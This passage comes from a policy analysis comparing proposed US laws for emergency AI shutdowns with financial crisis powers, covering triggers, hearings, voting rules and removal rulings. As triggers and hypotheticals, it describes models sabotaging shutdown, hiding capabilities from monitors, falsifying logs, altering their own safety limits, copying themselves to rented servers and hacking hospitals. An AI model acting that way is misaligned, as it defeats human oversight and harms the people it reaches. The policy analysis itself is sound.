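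Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The order takes effect |
| March 4 | Last day for the Secretary to notify Congress |
| March 11 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the company asked on March 11 |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
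| July 9 | A final order issued on April 10 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A single full finding could keep the model offline for 130 days. A company that believes it has a good case can shorten that time by requesting a hearing early, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the company requested a hearing on March 2, it would have a decision by April 1 and could restart the model by April 8 unless a final order had been issued.

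Forty-five days is a long time for an order based on a preliminary view, and 15 times as long as the 72-hour suspension that could serve the purpose a weekend serves in a bank closure. During that time the company could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let it lapse without issuing a final order, a court might never consider whether the evidence justified the first one.

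The case for the longer period is that investigators may need weeks to understand a model that has falsified its own logs, and a fair hearing takes time to prepare. The bill also bars the Secretary from issuing successive provisional orders on the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. Still, Congress could keep the 45 days for hard cases and require a second decision after the first few days.

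The rules for ending an order are better. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets the criteria, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Garad Jama, whose accounts the government froze by mistake after September 2001, waited nine months for the government to correct the error.

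The requirement for technical evidence is weaker. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using the department's published methods for judging such risks, but only if it has published relevant ones. Without them, the Secretary could issue a final order with no assessment. The duty would be much stronger if the bill set a deadline for publishing the methods.

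### What Congress and the public would learn

The Secretary would have to notify four congressional committees within three days of issuing or renewing any order. The FRONTIER Act applies this duty to provisional orders too, so the Secretary could not avoid scrutiny by relying on short suspensions. The committees would get the order, the reasons for it, any technical assessment and, if the company had no warning, an explanation of why. Secret material could go in a classified annex.

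Within seven days of an order's end, the Secretary would have to tell the committees why it ended. The committees would also get a report at least twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power.

The public would learn less. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions to protect trade secrets or national security, but need not publish provisional orders. If a provisional order shut down a popular model, users might wait six weeks for an official explanation.

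Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also apply to modified versions of the suspended model, and to later models that a developer trained largely on its outputs. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise make small changes and release the result under a new name. The order would also bind the company's affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and worked with the company to evade it. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, and every day would count as a new violation. Anyone who broke an order wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

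### The exclusive-means clause

The most unusual part of section 8 limits the rest of the government. Federal officials, expressly including the president, could restrict a frontier model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk only through the section's procedure. No other law would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8, and a developer could ask a court to block any attempt to bypass the procedure.

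This would close off most of the improvised routes officials might take now, such as a stretched reading of the president's emergency economic powers. It would also prevent anyone else in the federal government from stepping in on those grounds if the Secretary refused to act.

The clause would have had less effect on the two interventions that officials made in 2026, because whether it applies depends on the reason for an action. Anthropic could have challenged the Commerce Department's June export order as unlawful if the department had issued it largely because Anthropic's models posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the clause would not have applied if the reason was foreign access to sensitive technology.

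The NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research is harder to classify. A request can have the effect of restricting development, so the clause would cover it if the reason was also an imminent catastrophic risk. But the remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which changes nothing for a request because companies are already free to refuse it. A company that had chosen to cooperate would also be unlikely to sue. The Secretary would not have to notify Congress of a request, since only an order triggers that duty.

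### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would first require the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. The rules would require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

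These rules partly answer Colgan and colleagues' criticism that current proposals neglect how to carry out a decision. A company that has built and maintained an off switch can obey a shutdown order much faster than one that first has to work out how to shut its system down.

The emergency power becomes available when the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but, again, needs nobody's agreement. There are four kinds of covered incident:

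- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Unintended conduct by the model kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

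Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, told Roll Call that it is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm". Officials could use the power only after an incident, but just one of the four kinds of incident requires any deaths or damage. They could act against a model that had hidden something from its monitors, even if it had hurt nobody. They could not act on good evidence that a model was about to help someone build a biological weapon, although the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary do so.

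Nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts as a covered incident. In red-teaming, testers attack a model in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The exclusion is reasonable, because developers might otherwise avoid looking for dangerous behaviour. But the Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment, and the bill leaves it unclear whether the exclusion still applies once a model has escaped from the test.

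After an incident, the Secretary could order the company to take any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance, for example by audit or inspection. The order would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would have no explicit duty to lift it once the danger had passed.

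The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It could reach a court weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act, which would make it wait for a final order.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, ten times the penalty for breaking the bill's other rules. But one clause could weaken this penalty considerably, because it excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the violation within 30 days of discovering the defect. The clause makes sense for a late incident report, but it applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company whose off switch failed could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch while the model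 kept running.

### How the bills compare with the systemic risk exception

| | Systemic risk exception | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The cheapest resolution of a failed bank would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and acting would reduce the harm | A frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred outside testing |
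| Decider | Treasury secretary, after two-thirds votes by the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards and consultation with the president | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a subordinate | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Duration | No fixed term, but limited to winding up the failed bank | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days, renewable | No limit |
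| Notice to Congress | Within three days | Within three days | A report, with no deadline |
| Review | GAO reports within 60 days and again 180 days later; the bank's regulator also reports | Hearing within the department, then a federal district court after a final order | Reconsideration by the Secretary; federal appeals court |

Both bills focus on protecting the company that receives an order, which gets a hearing or a reconsideration and can then go to court. The systemic risk exception also provides for independent auditors to examine the decision afterwards, whether or not anyone complains. Neither AI bill does. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly GAO report, but that report covers the market for independent verifiers.

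That omission matters most when a company does not object. A developer might accept a suspension to stay on good terms with the government, or because its rivals had received the same order. No court would then consider the evidence, and Congress would have only the Secretary's own account. A GAO review on the 60-day schedule that now applies to bank rescues would give Congress an independent account.

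In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a mid-sized firm loses control of a frontier model it has licensed and adapted, and the model falsifies logs. Falsifying logs is plainly concealment under the AI Kill Switch Act, but the bill covers only companies that offer a model to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The firm would probably be too small, unless the department had used its power to update the definitions.

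The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering the firm, because it has no revenue threshold for emergency orders and counts the original training run towards an adapted model's computing total. The firm might therefore qualify as a frontier developer, although it did only the final stage of training. If it did not qualify, the Secretary could serve the original developer with an order that also covered modified versions. That order would bind the firm only if the firm knew of it and was acting together with the developer, which seems unlikely if the firm was running its own copy. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the Act to anyone who operates a frontier model.

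The two bills also conflict. If Congress passed both as written, the FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means clause would bar a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophic risk, because the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8. Government lawyers could reply that the order was based on a past incident. But an order would often be based on both, since the reason for shutting down a model that has just attacked someone is that it may do so again. A developer would therefore have an obvious argument for challenging the order in court during the emergency.

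### Revisions and newer proposals

Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although their sponsors can reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act has also changed since July. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published on November 23, an update would create an Office of AI Security, guarantee independent verifiers access inside companies, and require developers to report more kinds of incident. It might also add civil penalties for near misses. None of the changes listed there concerns emergency orders, so the July text remains the best guide to those orders.

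The update would also change how the bill treats state laws. In July the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The new version reportedly sets a federal minimum standard, which states could presumably exceed.

Senators have discussed a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Anthropic reportedly had its own draft bill in October.

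On November 19, three House members released an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. States could adopt stronger protections. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

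California may move sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that included a kill switch, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that revived the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Under the resulting recommendations, released on November 18, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

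Both November proposals are too general to compare with the bills. Bureau of AI points out that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would show an "emergency" in California or a "serious and immediate danger" under the SAFE AI Act.

Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act might leave room for a Californian shutdown power. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, independent auditing and incident reporting. California's plan for mandatory independent testing would clearly conflict with that ban, but emergency shutdown is not one of the three areas, and the exclusive-means clause binds only federal officials. A developer could then face orders from Washington and Sacramento about the same model, with different tests for lifting them.

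Newsom leaves office in January, before the legislature can act on the recommendations. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

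## How the legal trigger is worded

Both House bills define their triggers in far more detail than the three financial laws, which rely on phrases such as "unusual and exigent circumstances". Detail makes a law easier to apply but can exclude an emergency that nobody foresaw. A loose phrase can cover such an emergency, but officials may also stretch it, as they did in October 2008.

### Rules, standards and the unforeseen case

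The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but a dictionary will not settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words open texture in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that lawmakers cannot eliminate it because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided how to weigh the interests at stake in cases they did not foresee. Lawmakers who never thought about the toy car never decided how much peace and quiet to give up for the children who enjoy it, so someone has to decide that when the case arises.

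Lawmakers can try to avoid the choice by fixing a strict definition in advance, but Hart objected that they would then be deciding future cases "in the dark".

Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, thought that even the plain cases were less plain than Hart supposed. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller imagined a working truck set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to decide whether the rule should exclude it without asking what the rule is for. Officials who consider the purpose of an emergency law may avoid using it foolishly, but they may also use that purpose to justify going beyond the law's words.

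The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow found in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules typically cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. He defined a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. A rule might list the chemicals that a factory may not release into the water, while a standard would ban "hazardous" releases and leave a court to decide later which chemicals were hazardous.

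A rule is worth writing if people will use it often. Suppose a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard and saves $10,000 each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 100 uses. Officials have used the systemic risk exception six times in 35 years, so this arithmetic favours a standard for emergencies. But it ignores the fact that officials write a rule in a calm year and apply a standard in the middle of a crisis, when they may have only hours to argue about what it means.

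Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, pointed out that a standard works almost like a rule if everyone knows that the court will rely on a particular government study. An AI agency could get the same effect by publishing the tests it would use to judge whether a model was dangerous.

### What the financial wordings leave open

All three financial triggers are standards. None of them mentions a number of failed banks, a fall in share prices or any other figure.

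| Power | Wording | What officials have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk exception | "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" | What the cheapest resolution of a bank would do to the economy, and how much harm is serious |
| Section 13(3) | "unusual and exigent circumstances" | How far conditions are from normal, and how urgent they are |
| FSOC designation | "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States" | Whether a firm might cause harm, with no minimum likelihood and no time limit |

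Under the exception, the Treasury secretary must find that harm "would" follow, while the Financial Stability Oversight Council needs to find only that a firm "could" pose a threat. A 5 percent chance of disaster is enough for "could" but hardly for "would". Section 13(3) describes present conditions, so it ordinarily requires no forecast. The designation wording is also loose enough that the Council has twice redefined what counts as a threat without action by Congress.

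### From one failing bank to a whole industry

The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program of October 2008 is the clearest case of officials stretching a financial trigger. They used an exception to the rules on handling a failing bank to guarantee the new debt of almost any bank that wanted to take part.

The decision took about ten days. *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* (Davison, 2019), a history by an FDIC historian, describes how officials came to think that the systemic risk exception was the only tool they had left. They believed that Congress, which had only reluctantly approved a $700 billion rescue fund earlier that month, would not provide more money. They thought the fund itself was an unlikely source, and that the Federal Reserve had no power to guarantee bank debt directly. The Treasury also feared that investors would move their money to countries with stronger guarantees.

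The text of the systemic risk exception did not clearly cover what the agencies wanted to do. The Treasury secretary had to find that applying the least-cost rules to "an insured depository institution" would cause serious harm. The FDIC could then "take other action or provide assistance under this section". The agencies therefore had to read both the trigger and the resulting power broadly.

To interpret the trigger, they relied on the Dictionary Act, a general law under which singular words in a statute include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. "An institution" could therefore mean many institutions, or all of them. They also argued that the danger came from a shortage of cash across the whole system, so rescuing banks one at a time, after they had begun to fail, would cost more and not stop the panic.

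GAO examined this argument in its 2010 review and found "some support" for it. Nothing in the 1991 debates showed that Congress had meant to exclude an industry-wide crisis. GAO cited some contrary evidence in a footnote. In February 1992, two months after the law passed, the chairman of the Senate banking committee submitted an analysis stating that a determination must concern "a specific, named institution".

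The agencies had more trouble showing that they had the power to act. Other parts of the law normally barred the FDIC from helping an open bank that was not in trouble, and from using the insurance fund to benefit a bank's parent company, but the new programme did both. The agencies relied on the word "or" to argue that "under this section" limited only "assistance", so the section's restrictions did not apply to "other action".

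GAO accepted that this reading had some support too, but raised four doubts about it:

- Congress used "action" and "assistance" interchangeably elsewhere in the section, so it probably did not mean two different things here.
- The exception expressly waived the two least-cost provisions and no others. The FDIC itself had held since 1992 that the ban on helping healthy open banks survived a systemic risk determination, and it applied that ban when it helped Citigroup a month after announcing the guarantees.
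- If a payment broke the restrictions on assistance, officials could make the same payment and call it "other action". The restrictions would then restrict nothing.
- Congress passed the 1991 law to rein in FDIC rescues, so it is hard to believe that an exception to a cost rule was meant to give the agency broader powers than it had ever held.

The agencies replied that Congress had amended the exception in May 2009 without ending the programme, which suggested that Congress accepted their reading. They also relied on a doctrine, which the Supreme Court has since abandoned, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. GAO gave both points some weight but thought the FDIC's inconsistency weakened the case for deference. No court had ruled on the question, and GAO asked Congress to clarify the law.

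Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote back that GAO had acknowledged the statute supported the agencies' decisions. His summary was more favorable than the review itself, in which GAO found "a number of questions" about the agencies' reading of the statute.

The claim that officials had no alternative is stronger as a defence of the policy than as a legal argument. Their prediction about Congress was reasonable, because the House had voted down the first version of the rescue fund on September 29. But urgently needing a power does not mean Congress granted it. Officials could have started the guarantees and asked Congress, which could settle the legal question, to approve them within a few weeks.

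According to the *Texas Law Review* article *Guarantor of Last Resort*, regulators in several countries used guarantees in the crisis even when they had to stretch their authority. The article proposes a standing power to issue emergency guarantees, with limits written in advance. In an AI emergency, officials will probably stretch some other law in the same way if the only emergency power the law gives them does not fit the danger.

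### Keeping a trigger vague on purpose

Some vagueness is deliberate. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress gave officials broad discretion to respond to a range of dangers because systemic risk is unpredictable and moves fast. Firms can also more easily work out how to avoid or meet a precise trigger. Kaplow notes that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple tax rules. If the law promised to protect every depositor at banks with more than $100 billion of deposits, large depositors would move their money to those banks, and smaller banks would have a reason to merge.

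An AI developer would usually want to stay below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It could stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, using a tenth less computing power, and the emergency power would not apply to it.

Companies can plan around a precise threshold more easily when it measures something they control, such as how much computing power they use. A threshold of 50 deaths is harder to plan around because companies don't choose how many people an accident kills. Lawmakers therefore risk less by being precise about the size of the harm than by being precise about which companies and models the law covers.

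Even a precise figure leaves some room for argument. The FRONTIER Act counts deaths and damage from "a single incident". If a model breaks into 300 companies over several weeks and costs each of them $4 million, the total is $1.2 billion. Whether that passes the bill's $1 billion threshold depends on whether the break-ins count as one incident or 300.

The main problem with a vague trigger is that nobody can predict what officials will do. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* calls the government's approach "adhocracy", meaning a persistent failure to define clear principles for responding to the crisis. The essay concedes that few citizens regret the improvisations that worked. But creditors had to guess which firms the government would save, and some guessed wrong about Lehman Brothers. Under a vague AI trigger, a hospital that depends on an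 AI model would similarly have to guess whether the model would still be running next week.

A vague standard can also protect officials who do nothing, because it is hard to prove that it required them to act. An agency could reduce both problems by publishing examples of events it would and would not treat as emergencies. If the standard stayed broad, the agency could still act against a company that stayed just outside the examples.

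### Two AI cases

Suppose a large developer's model, in ordinary commercial use, copies itself to rented servers without permission and breaks into the networks of 30 hospitals. Staff switch to paper records in time. Nobody has died, and the damage so far is $20 million.

Suppose another developer tests a model before release and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The model has never left the company's computers, and nobody has misused it.

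| Trigger | Hospital break-ins | Virus ability found in testing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people have died | No | No |
| Imminent catastrophic risk (FRONTIER Act) | Only if officials can show a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Probably, if release is near |
| A covered incident "has occurred" (AI Kill Switch Act) | Yes | No |
| The model "would" seriously harm public safety | Probably, if the break-ins are continuing | Only if officials expect someone to use the ability |
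| The model "could pose a threat" to public safety | Yes | Yes, along with many other frontier models |

A simple count of deaths misses both cases, but it has the advantage of being a plain rule. Hart thought lawmakers could write a plain rule against killing because very few other facts about a case matter as much. Likewise, hardly anyone would deny that 50 deaths caused by an AI model are an emergency. A death toll could therefore be enough by itself to justify an order, but it should not be the only ground for one.

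The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by using its figures in a forecast. It might still not cover the virus model if the developer had shelved it. The U.S. House text counts "storage" as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend only development, deployment or internal use. If the company just stored the model on a server that thieves might break into, the Secretary would have no activity to suspend.

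The "has occurred" test is the easiest to check. The hospital case meets it on the first day, without any forecast of deaths. The virus model cannot meet it, because having an ability does not count as an incident and the bill excludes structured testing.

A standard modelled on the financial laws can cover both cases, but its wording matters. "Would" may be too strict for the virus model, since officials might think misuse unlikely but disastrous. "Could" is so loose that it might cover any model with advanced knowledge of biology. Congress also should not simply copy the systemic risk exception, because a power to prevent "serious adverse effects on economic conditions" might let officials suspend a model for putting call centre staff out of work.

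### Matching the standard to the action

GAO's strongest doubts in 2010 were about the agencies' view that, under the exception, one finding allowed the FDIC to give any kind of help to any kind of company, as long as officials thought it necessary. The Dodd-Frank Act kept the broad wording about serious adverse effects but limited the exception to banks in receivership, so officials can no longer use a loose reading of "serious" to support a whole industry.

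The AI bills tie their powers less closely to the strength of the finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order, which can impose the same restrictions as a final order for half as long. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model could be fully shut down for hiding something from a monitor, and the main limit is that the action must be "proportionate".

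Another part of the AI Kill Switch Act takes a better approach. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require the department to consider, for its rules, graduated controls that apply on evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, before one has occurred. Congress could apply the same idea to emergency orders. Officials who found a credible risk might require a developer to preserve its records, switch off one ability or delay a release for a few days. A suspension lasting weeks would need a finding that serious harm was likely or had already begun.

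In the virus case, officials could then block requests about viruses and hold back the release while they investigated, without having to prove that a disaster was coming. The law would still need the stronger power, with a stricter test, or officials facing a real catastrophe would be tempted to stretch the weaker one, as they did in 2008. But a broad standard is safer when it allows only narrow actions, because officials who misread it can do only limited damage.

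## How many officials must agree

The looser the legal standard for declaring an emergency, the more the decision depends on who applies it. The financial laws require several officials to agree that the standard is met, while both House bills on AI leave the decision to one cabinet secretary. Requiring more signatures can block good orders as well as bad ones, and it may add little if everyone who signs has read the same memo or answers to the same president.

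### Agreement and consultation

A law can give an official a veto by requiring their agreement, or it can require only that the decision-maker consult them. The Treasury secretary cannot use the systemic risk exception if the FDIC's board votes against it, but can lawfully use it against the president's advice. In practice, the president could fire the secretary, so having to consult the president is close to having to ask permission. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Secretary consult a subordinate, which is a much weaker check.

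The orderly liquidation authority has the most elaborate voting rules of the four financial powers. It is Dodd-Frank's alternative to bankruptcy for a failing financial company, such as the parent of a large bank. The Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board must each recommend its use in writing. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find, among other things, that the company has defaulted or is in danger of doing so, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private alternative would prevent the default. If the company's directors object, a court must also approve.

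The voters change if the company or its largest American subsidiary is a securities broker or an insurer. For a broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes the place of the FDIC's board. For an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office does.

| Power | Who must agree | Whom they must consult | Fewest people in favour, with every seat filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk exception | Two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, Treasury secretary | President | 10 |
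| Section 13(3) | Five Federal Reserve governors, Treasury secretary | Nobody | 6 |
| FSOC designation | Two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the Treasury secretary | The firm's main regulator | 7 |
| Orderly liquidation, most companies | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, two-thirds of the FDIC's board, Treasury secretary | President | 10 |
| Orderly liquidation, brokers | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, two-thirds of the SEC, Treasury secretary | President, FDIC | 10 |
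| Orderly liquidation, insurers | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, director of the Federal Insurance Office, Treasury secretary | President, FDIC | 7 |

The variants for brokers and insurers require approval from an agency that knows the industry. This works better for brokers, which the SEC supervises, than for insurers, which the states supervise. For insurers, the approval comes from the director of the Federal Insurance Office, a small part of the Treasury. The Treasury secretary appoints that director and must also approve, so two of the three approvals come from the same department.

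Vacancies can also reduce the number of votes needed. For orderly liquidation and FSOC designation, the two-thirds rule counts only members then serving. The systemic risk exception refers only to two-thirds of the members of each board, which most naturally means the same thing.

### What extra votes do to mistakes

Suppose three bodies independently judge whether there is an emergency. Each certifies a real emergency with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1.

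If all three must agree, a false alarm gets through only when all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But declaring a real emergency also takes three correct votes, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the government would miss 27.1 percent of real emergencies.

If two votes out of three are enough, a false alarm leads to a declaration when exactly two bodies are wrong (2.7 percent) or all three are (0.1 percent), for a total of 2.8 percent. By the same arithmetic, the government misses 2.8 percent of real emergencies.

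Most alarms will probably be false, so the last column below supposes that officials consider 100 alarms, of which 10 are real.

| Rule | False alarms acted on | Real emergencies missed | Share of orders that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Any one of three can act | 27.1% | 0.1% | 29% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% | 79% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% | 99% |
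| Three bodies that always vote alike | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Even a fairly reliable official, acting alone, would be wrong in half of the orders issued. Letting any one of several officials act is worse. Congress would move in that direction if it passed both House bills, which would give two secretaries separate powers to shut down a model.

The gains from voting disappear if the three bodies always vote alike, because three identical votes contain no more information than one. Partial overlap also reduces the gains substantially. Suppose the three bodies vote alike in half of all cases because they rely on the same dossier, and judge independently in the other half. Under the unanimity rule, false alarms rise from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, while the government still misses 18.6 percent of real emergencies.

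The example also assumes that officials vote the same way whatever the rule is. The political scientists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer questioned this assumption for juries in 1998. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote to convict matters only if everyone else has also voted to convict, and a juror who reasons this way may treat the others' presumed votes as evidence of guilt. An official might likewise approve a doubtful order, expecting two other bodies to catch any error, and if all three think this way, nobody examines the evidence properly.

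### Shared evidence and shared interests

GAO found that staff at the agencies had shared drafts and data before the votes on the March 2023 rescue, so the votes were not independent in the sense the example assumes. Sharing live data was sensible, since no agency could see every bank. But if the data had been misleading, it would have misled all the agencies.

The two boards also had a similar interest in the outcome. The Federal Reserve had been the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC had supervised Signature, so each agency had a reason to prefer a rescue that limited the damage from the failure of a bank it supervised. GAO noted that the FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before the bank failed. There is no evidence that this interest influenced either vote, but a body with no supervisory record to defend would have been a better check.

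The bodies also share members. The Comptroller and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sit on the FDIC's board and vote on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the chairs of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve also vote.

Both boards recommended the systemic risk exception in all six cases in which officials turned to it. The cases may have been strong, or the boards may have been weak checks. The votes alone are not enough to tell which, because a chair who expects to lose a vote will seldom call one. Designation has produced more open disagreement. The Council's insurance expert voted against designating Prudential and MetLife and was outvoted both times. A majority can be right when an expert disagrees, but those dissents at least put a contrary view on the record.

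### Who holds the votes now

No more than three of the FDIC board's five members may belong to the same party, according to Banking Dive. American Banker's *Travis Hill confirmed as FDIC chair* reported that two seats were vacant, both reserved for members outside the majority party. The FDIC's directory also shows no vice chairman and an empty director's seat. The remaining members were Hill, Comptroller Jonathan Gould and Russell Vought, then the acting head of the CFPB.

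Vought's term ended on August 1, 2026, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, became acting director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). On September 17, the Senate Banking Committee voted along party lines to approve Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

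The party limit caps the number of seats one party can hold but does not require the president to fill the rest. In June, Senate Democrats complained that Trump had abandoned the practice of nominating regulators from the minority party, according to American Banker's *Senate Dems press White House to fill vacancies on FDIC, NCUA*. They also listed vacancies at the SEC, which would vote on liquidating a broker. The FDIC now has three directors in office, so its approval for a bank rescue takes two votes instead of four.

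The Federal Reserve Board is more mixed. The Federal Reserve's *Division of Board Members* (2026) listed seven governors on May 22. Trump first appointed Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, and he brought Kevin Warsh, the chairman, back to the Board in 2026. Biden appointed Michael Barr, Lisa Cook and Philip Jefferson. Jerome Powell, as Brookings notes, first joined under Barack Obama. Since a two-thirds vote takes five governors, Trump's three appointees would need at least two others to recommend a rescue.

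Long terms help keep the Board mixed. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next* lists the seven governors' terms as ending two years apart, from January 2028 to January 2040. A president who waits for terms to expire can therefore replace only about two governors in four years. But governors often leave early, and serve a little over five years on average.

### The president's power to remove them

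On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases that bear on whether these votes are independent. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Trump could fire Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without showing misconduct. The majority overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) explains that under the new rule, heads of agencies that exercise executive power cannot have protection from removal.

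The rule would very likely apply to the FDIC and the SEC too, although the case did not concern them, because both write and enforce regulations, much as the Federal Trade Commission does.

In the other case, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against the president. Trump had tried to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, after the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, who also votes on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, accused her of mortgage fraud. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111 years. The Court voted 5–4 to uphold the law that lets a president remove governors only "for cause". The majority relied on the independence of the early national banks, which it traced to a belief that politicians should not control monetary policy.

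The majority set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It also held that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. She keeps her seat while her lawsuit continues, and the Court did not decide whether Trump can eventually remove her.

One practical reason the Supreme Court gave for protecting governors was that, without real limits, a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would bear that in mind when voting. By the same reasoning, an FDIC director without protection may hesitate to refuse a rescue the president wants, even if the president never threatens anyone.

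Only one of the three approvals needed for a bank rescue, the Federal Reserve's, now comes from officials the president cannot dismiss at will. But Jones Day's *SCOTUS except for Federal Reserve Board for-cause removal provisions governing independent agencies* (2026) points out that the Court left open how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors have this protection. Voting to put a broker into liquidation is not monetary policy in the ordinary sense, so a future president might argue that the protection should not cover it.

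The rulings also limit how Congress could design an AI law. Congress could create a board to approve emergency orders, but the president could probably fire its members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court might look for founding-era precedents when it considers whether other officials can be protected from removal. A board that suspends AI models has no obvious precedent from that era.

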